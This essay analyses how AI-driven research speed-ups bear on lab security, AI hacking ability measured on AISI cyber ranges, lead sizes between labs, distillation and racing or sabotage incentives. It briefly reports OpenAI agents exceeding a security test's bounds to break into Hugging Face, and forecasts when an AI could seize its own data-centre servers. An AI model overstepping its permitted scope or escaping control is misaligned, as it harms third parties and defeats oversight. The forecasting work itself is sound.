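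Anthropic says it is now doing more to improve security. It has put off training its next model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its secrets. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and Claude is helping to replace software from outside suppliers. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools.

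The delay gives Anthropic time to secure the place where the new model will run, but research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. At a multiplier of 2, six weeks of research would produce as much software progress as 12 weeks at the human-only pace, so the company would have more secrets to protect by the time training began.

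Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date. It also notes that the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could confirm the company's security claims, but each is one more person who might leak a secret.

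Anthropic told the Financial Times that protecting the most powerful models against states is a national security problem that requires industry and government to cooperate. In an essay for IFP, an American policy institute, some of the researchers who created the RAND scale propose a national sprint to reach SL5. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a technical standard for data centres at that level, came out in May 2026.

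Even if companies protected their weights and secrets better, rivals could still copy a model through distillation, which trains one model on the output of another and requires no break-in. In September 2026, three American security agencies warned that six Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from American models on an industrial scale by collecting their answers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so rivals could not distil a company's best research AI if the company kept it to itself.

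## Do hacking abilities rise with the speed-up?

Faster AI research also produces AI that is better at hacking, and most potential targets are much easier to break into than an AI laboratory. In the AI 2027 security forecast, hacking ability rises faster than the speed of research. As the progress multiplier goes from 2 to 25, the length of the hacking tasks an AI can handle grows 80-fold. Tests in 2026 suggest a looser connection, because AI was already breaking into a hardened test network when the multiplier was probably only about 2. The multiplier is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous AI hacking is today, though it strongly affects how soon the danger will grow.

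### From benchmark scores to a hacking horizon

Dean starts by forecasting AI scores on Cybench, a set of problems from four professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams solved the easiest in 2 minutes and the hardest in 25 hours. The AI gets up to ten attempts at each problem and must cost no more than the people it would replace. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve that flattens near 100%. Dean fitted such a curve and projected 80% at the end of 2025 and 100% at the end of 2026.

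A score can't rise above 100%, so Dean measures later systems by their hacking horizon. This is the length of hacking task at which an AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a top five-person team. Competition problems are easier than real hacking because somebody designed each one to have a solution. Dean guesses that a team doing real work would have to try about five approaches before one succeeded, and so divides the competition times by five. An AI that solves every Cybench problem, including the 25-hour one, therefore gets a horizon of 5 hours.

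Beyond that point there are no benchmark scores to extrapolate, so Dean extends the horizon using the projected growth of the progress multiplier.

| Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Hacking horizon | Working time for the human team |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 5 hours | Most of a day |
| April 2027 | 5 | 24 hours | 3 days |
| August 2027 | 25 | 400 hours | 10 weeks |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200,000 hours | 100 years |

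From the first row to the last, the multiplier grows 500-fold and the horizon 40,000-fold. Dean gives no formula, but a simple one fits all four rows closely:

hacking horizon ≈ 5 hours × (multiplier / 2)^1.7.

Halving the multiplier cuts the horizon to about a third, since 2^1.7 is 3.2. If the multiplier in August 2027 were 12.5 instead of 25, the horizon would be about 120 hours, or three weeks of the team's work instead of ten. An error in the multiplier therefore causes a proportionally larger error in the hacking forecast.

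The ten people in Dean's January 2025 poll also estimated that an AI would need a horizon of 271 days to take control of its own servers in a data centre protected to SL4. Dean treats this as roughly 3,000 hours. The formula puts that horizon at a multiplier of about 86, so even a 25-fold speed-up would not be enough. AI systems can get past weaker limits much earlier. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI agents went beyond the bounds of a security test in July 2026 and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face.

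### Why the link is only an assumption

Dean acknowledges that the forecast assumes a high correlation between the multiplier and hacking ability. There is some reason to expect one, because both depend heavily on skill with software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's figures for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period.

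But the multiplier measures how fast AI software is improving, while the hacking horizon measures how capable an AI is. If a company's multiplier stayed at 5 for two years, its AI would keep improving and would presumably get much better at hacking, but the formula would leave its horizon at 24 hours.

The multiplier also depends on the supply of chips for experiments, which has little to do with hacking. In Kwa's model, an AI that can do 99% of research tasks could give a multiplier of 1.6 or 13, depending on how well extra labour can substitute for scarce chips. The AI would hack equally well in both cases, but the formula would give it a horizon of 3.4 hours in the first and 120 hours in the second.

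Even Dean's figures only partly follow the pattern. Between December 2024 and December 2026, the horizon grows 30-fold, from 10 minutes to 5 hours, while the multiplier rises from 1.05 to 2. For that rise, the formula gives only threefold growth. The figures for the scenario's fictional Chinese company also fit poorly. Its horizon grows tenfold as its multiplier rises from 4 to 10, where the formula gives less than fivefold growth, and then 40-fold as the multiplier rises from 10 to 200, where the formula gives about 160-fold.

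The assumption greatly changes the forecast for 2027. During 2026, Dean's horizon doubles every 4.6 months, almost exactly the rate AISI measured. In 2027, the doubling time shrinks to two weeks. At AISI's rate, the horizon would reach 29 hours by December 2027 instead of 200,000.

### How AI hacking improved in 2026

Nobody can currently measure the hacking horizon of the best models. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the leading models of spring 2026 almost always succeeded at the longest tasks, even with a tight limit on how much text they could process. Without the limit, they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon at all.

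AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and human experts would need around 20 hours to complete it, The Decoder reports. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Dean's curve puts the hacking horizon that spring at under two hours. If the 20 hours are one expert's working time, a team of five would need at least four hours, so Mythos Preview was probably ahead of the forecast. The network was an easy target, though, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

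AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, management and research. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software monitors for attacks. The goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted weakness for the model to find. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the target.

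According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

| Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | Cooling Tower, another early range | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
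| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AI researchers work in a similar way, so the skills behind the speed-up multiplier may overlap with hacking skills more than coding alone would suggest.

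The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one important Windows protection was switched off, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the network's configuration also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Because of that mistake, the test gives little evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside.

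The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the result as proof that AI can evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI considers its findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

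A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found clearer limits. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It was also hardly better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 51%. An attentive security team may therefore still make a large difference.

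Irregular's other results help explain how a small gain in skill could turn consistent failure into consistent success. On single tasks that simulate parts of a network attack, GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded 94% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time. But a full attack is a long chain of steps. If an attack has 32 steps and none can be retried, a model with a 94% chance of success at each step would complete the attack 14% of the time, while one with a 99% chance would complete it 72% of the time. Real models can retry failed steps, so these figures are only illustrative.

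### What the multiplier says about cyber risk

The estimated speed-up from AI changed much less over this period. Lifland and his colleagues' estimates for Anthropic imply a progress multiplier of about 1.3 in May and 1.9 in November. By the formula, the hacking horizon should have doubled. Models went from getting all the way through a weakly defended network in some attempts to breaking into a hardened one every time. That looks like more than a doubling, although cyber-range results don't convert neatly into hours. The comparison also mixes companies, since the multiplier is for Anthropic and the successful models are OpenAI's.

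Someone who watched only the multiplier would have had little warning of what the Astra models could do. Direct tests of hacking ability measure current risk better and can be run on a finished model within days, whereas METR needed more than two months inside Anthropic to estimate the research speed-up. OpenAI bases its highest cyber risk level, "Critical", on hacking ability rather than research speed. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower and both Astra models as Critical, and AISI said its results support that rating.

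The multiplier is more useful for estimating how quickly today's test results will go out of date. Suppose the hacking horizon grows in step with overall AI progress and would double every 4.7 months without AI's help. Suppose also that it starts at 5 hours and that software accounts for three-quarters of AI progress.

| Progress multiplier | Horizon in Dean's forecast | Doubling time of the horizon | Horizon after three months at this pace |
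|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 hours | 3.4 months | 9 hours |
| 5 | 24 hours | 5 weeks | 29 hours |
| 25 | 400 hours | About a week | About 22,000 hours |

The first horizon is a range because Dean's figures and the formula give different values below a multiplier of 2. The last two columns also depend on an assumption, and the 22,000-hour figure extends the trend far beyond any measurement. But in them, the multiplier is a speed, so the risk depends on how long the speed-up lasts as well as how large it is. A brief period at a multiplier of 25 could be as dangerous as a long one at 5.

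Testers have trouble keeping up with AI even at today's pace. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Such a range takes five months to build. In that time, AI would make as much progress as it would in about seven months without AI's help at a multiplier of 1.5, 20 months at 5, and nearly eight years at 25. At the higher speeds, evaluators would need AI to help build the tests, or each test could be obsolete before they finished it.

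### Can defenders speed up as much as attackers?

AI that is better at hacking need not lead to more successful attacks, because defenders can use it too. Chan and colleagues argue that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, AI could speed up both threats and countermeasures, so that they keep pace with each other. In biology, by contrast, they argue that AI might help design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to manufacture it and give it to each patient.

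AI can do much of the defensive work. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams' AI systems searched for 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that by August 2025 they had found 54 (77%) and fixed 43, at about $152 per fix. A year earlier, they had found 37%. AISI also spent two weeks using leading models to search its own research platform for problems, and found and fixed several real ones.

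But defenders have to do more than attackers. The DARPA systems left 27 of the 70 flaws unfixed, and an attacker might need only one. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time. Consistent with that view, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the rise may come from investigators getting better at recognising AI's involvement.

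Installing an existing fix is often the slowest part of defence. Software updates cost almost nothing to copy, but each organisation still has to test them, schedule downtime and deal with old systems that it cannot update. Meanwhile, the fix may help attackers work out what the flaw was. Suppose that takes them 20 days without AI. The table compares an organisation that takes 30 days to install fixes with one that takes three. The speed-up in the table is how much faster the attackers work, not the progress multiplier.

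| Speed-up of attackers' work | Time to prepare an attack | Exposure if installation takes 30 days | Exposure if installation takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 10 days | None |
| 1.5-fold | 13 days | 17 days | None |
| 5-fold | 4 days | 26 days | None |
| 25-fold | Less than a day | 29 days | 2 days |

Most of the slow organisation's added exposure comes from the first fivefold speed-up in attacks, and a further fivefold speed-up adds only three days. The fast organisation is safe until the speed-up is well above fivefold. So a moderate speed-up mainly threatens slow organisations, while an extreme one would also threaten well-run ones. Attackers were already fast before the latest models. In May 2025, NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* warned that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in attacks had shrunk to days.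 Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours.

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, tested both arguments in October 2026. Security researchers reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites were fixed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,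 but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

Defenders partly succeeded here, because they used AI to find the flaws and a fix was available before any reported mass attack. But somebody had a working attack within five days, so a website that installed updates once a month could have been exposed for more than three weeks. Limiting access gave some sites extra time, but it kept visitors out and required staff who could make that decision quickly, which many small organisations don't have.

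Murphy and Stone (2025) focus on these organisations in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They argue that many companies run old software, have too few security staff and install fixes slowly, partly because they assume that attackers won't bother with them. That assumption may have been reasonable when each attack took an expert's time, but AI makes it much cheaper to attack a small target. A company with $5,000 worth of data to steal is not worth attacking if human hackers would charge $20,000 for the break-in, but it is worth attacking for $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs. This change depends on the cost and skill of the models that attackers can use, and could happen even if AI research never sped up further.

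For now, the strongest models are closed, so their developers can monitor users and refuse dangerous requests. Those protections do not carry over reliably to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In tests covering models up to February 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* explains that AISI sees this gap as time for defenders to prepare using the stronger closed models. An organisation that updates its systems every three months could complete only one or two rounds of updates in that time. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects the abilities shown in Zero Energy to reach open-weight models during 2027.

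## Does a larger speed-up widen the leader's lead?

A larger speed-up widens the leader's lead in capability, but it doesn't necessarily lengthen the lead in time. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones while AI research accelerates, that gap will represent much more progress than it does now. How far a rival falls behind also depends on how many chips it has and how much it can copy.

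### Leads in time and in capability

Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, four months apart. The leader reaches a progress multiplier of 5 on 1 January, and the follower reaches it on 1 May. In those four months, the leader makes as much software progress as people alone would make in 20 months, while the follower only gets to where the leader stood on 1 January. From May onwards they advance equally fast, so the follower stays four months behind, a gap equal to 20 months of software progress by people alone.

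The table gives the gap in months of progress at the pace people would achieve without AI.

| Progress multiplier | Software gap, 4-month lead | Gap in overall AI progress, 4-month lead, software share three-quarters | Software gap, 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 45 |
| 25 | 100 | 76 | 225 |

The calculation assumes that the laboratories have equal compute, follow the same path and take nothing from each other. Changing these assumptions can make the gap much larger or smaller. The next table shows the software gap one year after the leader reaches its multiplier, for a follower that starts four months behind.

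| What the follower does | Multiplier of 1.5 | Multiplier of 5 | Multiplier of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the same path with equal compute | 6 | 20 | 100 |
| Makes half as much progress with the same AI, because it has fewer chips | 15 | 50 | 250 |
| Never uses AI for research | 10 | 52 | 292 |
| Copies each of the leader's models six months after the leader builds it | 9 | 30 | 150 |

If the follower is short of chips or never uses AI for research, the gap keeps growing after the first year. A follower that copies perfectly moves at the leader's pace even without research AI of its own, so the gap stays the same. A follower that stole the leader's current model and methods would close the gap completely, at least for a while.

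The gap can also close because the leader runs out of improvements. Suppose software can improve only tenfold more, and people alone would improve it fourfold a year. People alone would then need about 20 months to reach the limit, so the gap could never exceed 20 months of progress at their pace, even at a multiplier of 25. The follower would reach the same limit a few months after the leader.

### A lead that compounds

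If the multiplier is constant, the gap between laboratories on the same path grows once and then stops growing. It keeps growing only if progress keeps accelerating, as in AI 2027. Dean gives multipliers for the leading American and Chinese projects in that scenario. The last column below shows how much earlier the American project is estimated to have reached the Chinese project's multiplier, assuming the multipliers grew exponentially between the dates.

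| Date in the scenario | American multiplier | Chinese multiplier | Ratio | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 8 months |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 1 month |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.3 months |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 1.7 months |

The lag shrinks to a month because China steals the leading American model in early 2027. It stays short for the rest of the year, but the gap in capability becomes enormous. From April to August, the American project makes as much progress as human researchers alone would make in about 50 months, and the Chinese project makes 26 months' worth. From August to December, the figures are 88 years for the American project and 21 years for the Chinese one.

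Part of this gap comes from American cyberattacks, which Dean assumes slow the Chinese project by 40% in December. Without them, the Chinese multiplier would be about 330 and the ratio would be three to one. The effect is also much weaker at the multipliers that current evidence supports best. If the leader's multiplier is 5 and the rival's is 4, the leader gains one month of human-pace progress in each calendar month, compared with 15 months if the multipliers are 25 and 10.

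Ord argues that AI-driven research makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely because it widens the capability gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. The size of the gap depends on the generation time, which is the length of one round of improvement. Suppose each round doubles software quality. If rounds take four months, the leader's software is twice as good as that of a rival four months behind. If they take one month, it is 16 times as good, and if they take a week, more than 100,000 times.

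If each round also improves software by a larger factor than the last, the gap grows even when rounds don't get shorter. In the earlier example, where software quality squares every six months, a rival six months behind would trail by a factor of 2, then 4, then 16, then 256.

### Would there be a single winner?

A large gap in software does not guarantee lasting power. The leader would have to turn it into something durable, such as chips, money or military strength, before its rival caught up. At a multiplier of 25, the leader could make a lot of software progress in four months, but could complete only the usual four months of work on a factory.

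*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers who would gain power if AI progress accelerated in different ways. If better software alone could sustain the acceleration, it would most likely start in the United States and concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If the acceleration also required better chip technology, the countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would share in the gains. If it required robots to build many more chip factories, China and the Gulf states might be heavily involved, because they have strong industry and permissive regulation.

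The software leader would have a head start, because producing a large stock of improved chips takes many months and building new factories takes years. Davidson and colleagues also expect software to have the most room for improvement, estimating that it could multiply effective compute by about 10^13 before reaching its limits, compared with 10^6 for chip technology and 10^5 for chip production on Earth.

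But they estimate that the chance of sustained acceleration is about 50% with software alone, 75% with better chip technology, and 90% if chip production also increases. So there is a good chance that a long acceleration would depend on chip factories, and a few months' lead in software would then matter much less.

A single winner therefore seems unlikely if the multiplier stays around 1.5, since a four-month lead would be worth only six months of progress. A single winner is more plausible at 25, but Forethought's simulation gives less than a 20% chance of software improving that fast for a whole year. A multiplier of 5 is harder to judge, because the same four-month lead would be worth 20 months of progress. That could be decisive in hacking, where a better model is useful almost immediately, but not in manufacturing.

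### How far behind are the followers now?

Measured leads are still fairly short. In a May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months over a longer period, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

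The four-month estimate may be too low. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

In August, AI 2027's forecasters also doubted that the index measures the gap accurately. If Chinese developers were only four months behind, one of them should already have had a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, but the forecasters thought none did. Public benchmarks probably overstate how capable open models are, because developers can train for the tests. Open models have recently been eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with private questions, compared with four to six on public ones.

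Part of the leader's lead is in models it has not released. ChinaTalk points out that Epoch AI dates models by their public release, while American companies often keep their best models internal for months and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, which would make the American lead about nine months. If AI multiplied the pace of research by 5, a model kept internal for two months would hide ten months of progress at the human pace. At a multiplier of 25, it would hide more than four years. Comparisons of public models would then show little about how far ahead the leader was.

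The gap between American and Chinese models may have grown this autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index of benchmarks, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, and suggests that the lag could reach nine months. AI-driven research may have contributed, but the United States also tightened its chip controls and American companies made their models harder to copy. The index had also recently changed its methods. The scores are therefore weak evidence that a larger speed-up is already widening the lead.

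### What copying can recover

Followers can stay close partly because they learn from the leader's models. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A follower can skip some of that trial and error by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs. In one study, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

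The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that distillation removes half of that lead, about six and a half months. ChinaTalk argues that the total benefit of following is larger, because a follower can also learn which techniques work and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

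Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is more doubtful that copying can make up for a large shortage of chips. It guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Copying also takes time, because even a follower that understood a new method on the day the leader released it might need three months to train a model with it. In those three months, the leader would make 15 months of human-pace progress at a multiplier of 5, and 75 months at a multiplier of 25.

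Some Chinese developers also worry about always being followers. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media reported that he thought distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap with the leaders, and that it would be hard to overtake them that way.

American companies are also making distillation harder. ChinaTalk reports early evidence that Anthropic's new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. At OpenAI, testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But resellers still offer access to Claude in China, and a coding agent's edits and commands remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. A follower can check copied code by running it. Distillation may therefore remain most effective in coding,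 one of the skills that do most to speed up AI research.

### Why chips could matter more

A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia illustrates the gap in chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and estimates of cooling capacity to put the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the site is one of China's largest AI data centres but has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI projects that the Huawei site will grow to 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese site with the same power would have only 40% of the compute, which suggests that electricity is not the main obstacle.

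The effect of a chip shortage depends on whether labour can replace experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's research compute and an equal human staff would make software progress about 3.5 times more slowly than the leader. It could match the leader's pace with almost ten times the labour. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5, with equal weights on each, then even with unlimited researchers the laboratory would be eight times slower than the leader is with its current staff.

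Automation would make it harder for a follower to compensate for having fewer chips, because AI researchers need chips too. If AI did all the research, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's chips could run only a sixteenth as many AI researchers of the same kind. In Greenblatt's formula, its progress would be 16 times slower than the leader's, instead of 3.5 times slower. Epoch AI likewise expects that running more AI researchers could widen the leaders' advantage even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. A follower would still benefit from copying, and earlier improvements are usually easier to find.

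But as progress accelerated, part of the leader's compute advantage would give it a shorter lead in time. In IFP's figures, a 16-fold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, which implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. If both countries progressed four times as fast overall, a follower with equally good software and a sixteenth of the training compute would be only about three months behind, though the gap in capability would be the same as before. A higher multiplier therefore widens the capability gap that comes from being late or from slower research, but not the gap that comes directly from smaller training runs.

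New American controls could make the chip shortage worse. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that remotely rented chips supply nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips supply another fifth. If the leading Chinese laboratories lost both, the 16-fold ratio would rise to about 29-fold, which at the current pace would add almost three months to their lag. But large companies' stockpiles would reduce the effect, and middlemen may find other places to rent chips.

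Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that an advantage in compute compounds into better algorithms, and that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by restricting chips and distillation. At a multiplier of 5, that lead would equal 5 to 10 years of software progress at the human pace. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so its estimate deserves some caution, although the reasoning about experiments is sound.

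China could also concentrate its chips in one project. When AI 2027 came out, AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. In AI 2027's scenario, China gives 10% of the world's compute to a single national project, while the American leader has perhaps 15% to 20%. That gap is much smaller than IFP's 16-fold ratio, and there is no public sign that China has pooled its chips. The scenario may understate how quickly a Chinese project would fall behind if it could not copy or steal.

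### Do companies use their best models for research?

A company gets a large research speed-up only if it gives enough chips to research. Suppose two companies have the same number of chips, but the first gives 60% of them to research and the second gives 20%. If AI does all the research, Greenblatt's formula implies that the first will make software progress three times as fast. A consumer business could therefore slow a company's research by using chips that research needs, though its revenue might later pay for more chips.

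FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (October 2025) reported that only Anthropic seemed to be focusing heavily on speeding up its own research. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products like video and shopping, while Google DeepMind still emphasised fundamental research. FutureSearch saw little sign that xAI or Meta was trying to speed up research with AI. It considered this weak evidence for a slower takeoff, partly because Anthropic was also the company most likely to slow down for safety reasons.

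That review is now out of date for OpenAI, whose research agents work more hours than its staff. The judgement about Anthropic has held up better. The company relies heavily on Claude for research and has also delayed training its next model.

Anthropic also limited access to Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's security testing team expected competitors to develop similar abilities within 6 to 18 months. But the first signs of catching up came that same month, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which could also sometimes break into AISI's small simulated network.

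The leader's closest rival may therefore be another American company, one that has far more chips than any Chinese laboratory and trails the leader by weeks or a few months. Even a one-month lead would equal five months of progress at human pace with a multiplier of 5, and just over two years with a multiplier of 25. But companies with similar compute could easily change places before the multiplier gets that high.

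## Does a larger speed-up make racing, sabotage or agreed limits more likely?

When rivals are only months apart, a larger speed-up makes each month more valuable. That strengthens the case for agreed limits, but it also means a company or state has more to gain by hurrying, attacking a rival's project or cheating on an agreement. A one-month gain is worth six weeks of software progress at the human-only pace if the progress multiplier is 1.5, which few governments would take a serious risk for, and just over two years of progress if the multiplier is 25.

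### When does hurrying pay?

Suppose two equally matched laboratories are racing, and each can work carefully or hurry. The winner gets 1 point and the loser gets 0. Each laboratory that hurries adds a 5% risk of a disaster, which would take 1 point from both. The table gives one laboratory's average score. The numbers are invented to illustrate how the incentive to hurry changes when being first matters more.

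| | If hurrying alone wins 52% of the time | If hurrying alone wins 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only this laboratory hurries | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Only the rival hurries | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Both hurry | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Whatever its rival does, a laboratory does better by being careful if a head start hardly affects who wins, and by hurrying if a head start usually decides the race. In the second case, both laboratories hurry and score 0.35 each, when they could have scored 0.50 each if both had been careful.

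A greater danger could make caution the better choice. If each hurrying laboratory added a 30% risk of disaster, caution would be better in both columns, provided leaders think disaster is worse than defeat. If they think the two are equally bad, only the chance of winning counts, and hurrying is the better choice in the right-hand column even at a 30% risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might reason this way, as some people did in the Cold War when they said "better dead than Red". By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

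### How much could sabotage slow a rival?

In AI 2027, the United States and China use AI hackers against each other's AI projects, for example by corrupting training data or planting bugs that hold up research for weeks. Dean estimates how much these attacks reduce the victim's progress multiplier. The last column compares the two projects' hacking horizons.

| Date in the scenario | Slowdown of the Chinese project | Slowdown of the American project | American hacking advantage |
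|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2% | 1% | 2.5-fold |
| April 2027 | 3% | 2% | 2.4-fold |
| August 2027 | 10% | 3% | 4-fold |
| December 2027 | 40% | 5% | 50-fold |

The 40% figure rests largely on one question in the January 2025 poll. Respondents estimated that the American AI's hacking horizon would have to be about 23 times as long as the rival's for sabotage to add at least a month to the American lead within three months. Gaining a month in three means slowing the rival by about a third, so a 40% slowdown at a 50-fold advantage is consistent with the poll. But only about ten people were polled, and they were guessing about a kind of conflict that has never happened.

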